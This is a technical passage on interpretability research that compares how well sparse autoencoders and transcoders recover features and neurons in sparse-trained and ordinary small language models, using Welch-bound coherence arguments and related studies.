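Most of that advantage probably existed before the SAE was trained. The SAE raised specificity by 0.114 in the ordinary model but by only 0.033 in the sparse one. The sparse model's coordinates already scored 0.523, close to the score of the ordinary model's SAE latents. In this experiment, sparse training achieved most of what an SAE achieves for an ordinary model. This result is closer to the strong form of the idea, in which the model's own units are interpretable, than to the weak form, in which sparse training makes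 the model easier for an SAE to decompose.

It is also unclear how far the result extends. Mankash and colleagues scored only one trained model of each kind and used only strongly activating passages, which can make a unit look cleaner than it is. In an earlier pilot with 10-layer models, descriptions of the SAE latents at layer 6 fitted new passages equally well in the ordinary and sparse models (r = 0.419 for both). In the later 19-layer models, r averaged 0.570 for the ordinary model and 0.619 for the sparse one. The pilot covered only one layer and used shorter training, so it doesn't contradict the later result, but the benefit may depend on model size, depth or training time.

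### Looking for a known dictionary

Researchers usually can't check whether an SAE has found the right directions, because they don't know what those directions are. The top-k models of Korznikov and colleagues avoid this problem. Each MLP block's output is the sum of the output vectors of at most eight active neurons, and researchers can read those vectors from the weights. The neurons are also easy to interpret, so an ideal SAE trained on the block's output might be expected to find one latent for each neuron.

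Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of the middle layer of their main model. To favor the SAE, they gave it 8,192 latents, matching the layer's 8,192 neurons, and set k = 8, the same as in the model. They also trained a transcoder of the same size, which predicts the block's output from its input. For each neuron, they found the latent whose direction was most similar to the neuron's output vector, then averaged the cosine similarities.

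| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Decoder's match with the neurons' output vectors | 0.465 | 0.709 |

The SAE explained 96% of the variance, but most of its latents pointed in the wrong directions. A cosine of 0.465 corresponds to an angle of 62 degrees. Even if all 8,192 latents pointed in random directions, the closest one to a given neuron would typically have a cosine of about 0.24 with it, because there are so many latents.

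The result doesn't depend much on the SAE's design. The researchers also tried k = 4, k = 16 and two other SAE variants, with three runs each. The average cosine ranged from 0.365 to 0.469 for the SAEs and from 0.559 to 0.720 for the transcoders.

The average may obscure some successes because it weights all neurons equally. Some of the neurons that Korznikov and colleagues examined fire on 0.45% of tokens, and others on only 0.01%. A rare neuron contributes little to the total error, so learning its vector reduces that error only slightly. In the artificial data from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs recovered mainly the most common features, and the same may have happened here.

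#### Why the transcoder did better

The neurons are easier to find from the transcoder's input than from the SAE's, even though the transcoder must predict an output it never receives. A neuron in this model is active when its input weights have a large enough dot product with the block's input, so a transcoder that learned the same weights would make no errors. An SAE receives only the sum of the active neurons' output vectors and has to infer which neurons produced it.

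Korznikov and colleagues argue that the transcoder's success doesn't depend on having the same form as the MLP block, because it also won with k = 4, k = 16 and the other variants, where it can't reproduce the block exactly. However, these variants change only which latents the transcoder keeps. Its input still contains the information that determines which neurons fire, which gives it a large advantage in this test.

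That advantage may not carry over to ordinary models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that transcoders raised the loss of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model more than SAEs trained on MLP outputs did, at the same number of active latents. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found the opposite. The TinyStories test used a different measure, but the ranking of the two methods does vary between studies.

Finding neurons is also not quite the same as finding features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for latents that matched neurons in transcoders trained on ordinary models. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of neurons closely matched at least one latent in a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, and 93% did in one with about 256,000. About 9,800 of the smaller transcoder's latents reappeared in a second training run, and about 7,600 of those matched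 neurons.

A transcoder can find neurons in a model that wasn't trained to be sparse. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many of Gemma's neurons seem to respond to a single concept at their strongest activations but to several at weaker ones. The high recovery score in the top-k model is good evidence that transcoders can find a model's neurons, but it isn't evidence that those neurons are interpretable. The evidence for that comes from the separate description test.

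Korznikov and colleagues also report no SAE trained on any of their dense models, so the TinyStories study can't show whether SAEs work better on sparse ones. An error of 0.038 with only eight latents looks low, and an SAE on a dense model might need many more latents to match it. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the low error comes from the top-k rule and how much from the simplicity of children's stories.

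### How hard is it to separate eight vectors?

The SAE's poor recovery is less surprising given how crowded the space is. The layer has 8,192 output vectors in only 256 dimensions. The coherence of a set of vectors, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. If all vectors were perpendicular, it would be zero, but that is impossible with more vectors than dimensions. For N vectors in d dimensions, the Welch bound gives the smallest possible coherence:

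μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

With N = 8,192 and d = 256, μ is at least 0.0615. A classical theorem about sparse sums then uses the coherence to guarantee recovery. If a vector is a sum of k dictionary vectors, and

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then no other combination of k or fewer dictionary vectors gives the same sum, and standard algorithms will find the right one. With μ = 0.0615, the right-hand side is 8.6, so the guarantee covers at most 8 active vectors. The top-k model uses exactly 8, which puts it at the limit even if training had spread the output vectors as evenly as possible.

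Training is unlikely to have spread the neurons' output vectors far enough apart. Among 8,192 random vectors in 256 dimensions, the closest pair would have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.34, and the recovery guarantee would hold only when one or two vectors are active. The model's output vectors are probably less evenly spread than random ones, since several neurons that promote verbs, for example, should have similar output vectors.

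This is a worst-case bound, though, so it has to hold for every choice of eight vectors, including the most similar ones, and for any strengths. Most combinations are easier. If the vectors point in random directions, a sum of eight is almost certainly different from every other sum of eight, so the right answer is unique. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary is known, whereas an SAE has to learn it.

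#### A typical case

As a rough model of an SAE's input on an ordinary token, suppose that seven neurons are active at strength 1 and an eighth at strength 0.5, and that the neurons' output vectors have length 1 and random directions. The simplest encoder estimates each neuron's activation by taking the dot product of its output vector with the sum of all the output vectors, weighted by activation. The estimates are about 1 for the seven strong neurons and about 0.5 for the weak one. For inactive neurons, the estimates average zero but have a standard deviation of 0.17 because the vectors overlap.

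That error is small for any single neuron, but about 12 of the 8,184 inactive neurons will have readings above 0.5. An encoder that keeps the eight largest readings will usually find the seven strong neurons and then pick a wrong one instead of the eighth. A trained encoder can do somewhat better, but it still computes each latent with one dot product and can't try several combinations and compare them.

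The same calculation applies when developers widen a layer to make up for the performance lost to sparsity. According to the formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to their models' losses, a layer with 8 active neurons has to be about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 active neurons to perform equally well.

| Neurons in the layer | Active neurons | Inactive neurons that read higher than the weak one |
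|---|---|---|
| 3,562 | 64 | about 550 |
| 3,562 | 8 | about 5 |
| 8,192 | 8 | about 12 |

Widening the layer makes its output harder to decompose because it more than doubles the number of false candidates, but this loss is small compared with the gain from activating fewer neurons. By this calculation, a wide and very sparse layer should suit an SAE better than a narrower layer with 64 active neurons, even though the SAE in the TinyStories test failed to find most of the individual vectors.

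The width of the residual stream matters even more. With 768 dimensions instead of 256, the inactive neurons' readings would scatter by only about 0.10, and almost none of the 8,184 would exceed 0.5. Part of the SAE's difficulty may therefore come from the TinyStories models being small. Larger models have wider streams, but they also tend to have more neurons and many more features, and real activations vary in strength by much more than a factor of two.

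### Training the model for its dictionary

Researchers use L1 penalties and top-k rules to make particular units sparse, hoping that this will also help an SAE. A more direct method is to penalize the language model when its activations are hard for an SAE to reconstruct. A 2025 experiment tested this on a tiny GPT-2-style model with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. The model predicted Shakespeare's text one character at a time.

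The researchers placed SAEs on the residual stream before and after each block and trained them together with the language model. The model's training loss combined its cross-entropy with the SAEs' reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties. Dividing each reconstruction error by the size of the activations discouraged the model from lowering the error by shrinking them.

Those SAEs and the model had adapted to each other during training, so good scores from them would have been hard to interpret. The researchers therefore discarded them and trained new SAEs on the finished model and on one trained without the extra terms. They repeated this with ten pairs of models. With about 50 active latents, replacing activations with the new SAEs' reconstructions raised the loss less in the specially trained models than in the ordinary ones. This was true on average at all five positions, although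 the benefit was unreliable at one of them. The specially trained models also predicted text slightly better than the ordinary ones, perhaps because the extra terms reduced overfitting to a small training text.

The design avoids two problems with the tests on sparse models. The SAEs read the residual stream, where they can't copy neurons, and the researchers compared the two kinds of model at the same L0. The extra terms also don't favor particular coordinates. Rotating the stream can lower an L1 penalty on it but can't make reconstruction easier for an SAE, because the SAE's directions can rotate too.

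A model trained to suit SAEs should get better SAE scores almost by definition, but it might do so in an unhelpful way. For example, it could merge two features that often appear together into one direction, which would save a latent but make the features harder to tell apart. The researchers acknowledged this risk and saw no sign of it in the latents they worked with, but they gave no interpretability scores.

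A smaller rise in loss can also come from fixing a simple flaw in the SAE. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) compared several ways of adjusting an SAE or the language model after ordinary SAE training. One briefly fine-tunes the SAE to keep the language model's predictions close to the originals, and others add small trainable adapters. All reduced the rise in loss by similar amounts, and combining them helped little more. Karvonen concludes that they probably correct the same error, which SAEs have when trained only on reconstruction. The Shakespeare models may have learned to avoid that error without representing their features any more clearly. If so, their advantage should mostly disappear once the SAEs on both kinds of model receive the same short fine-tuning.
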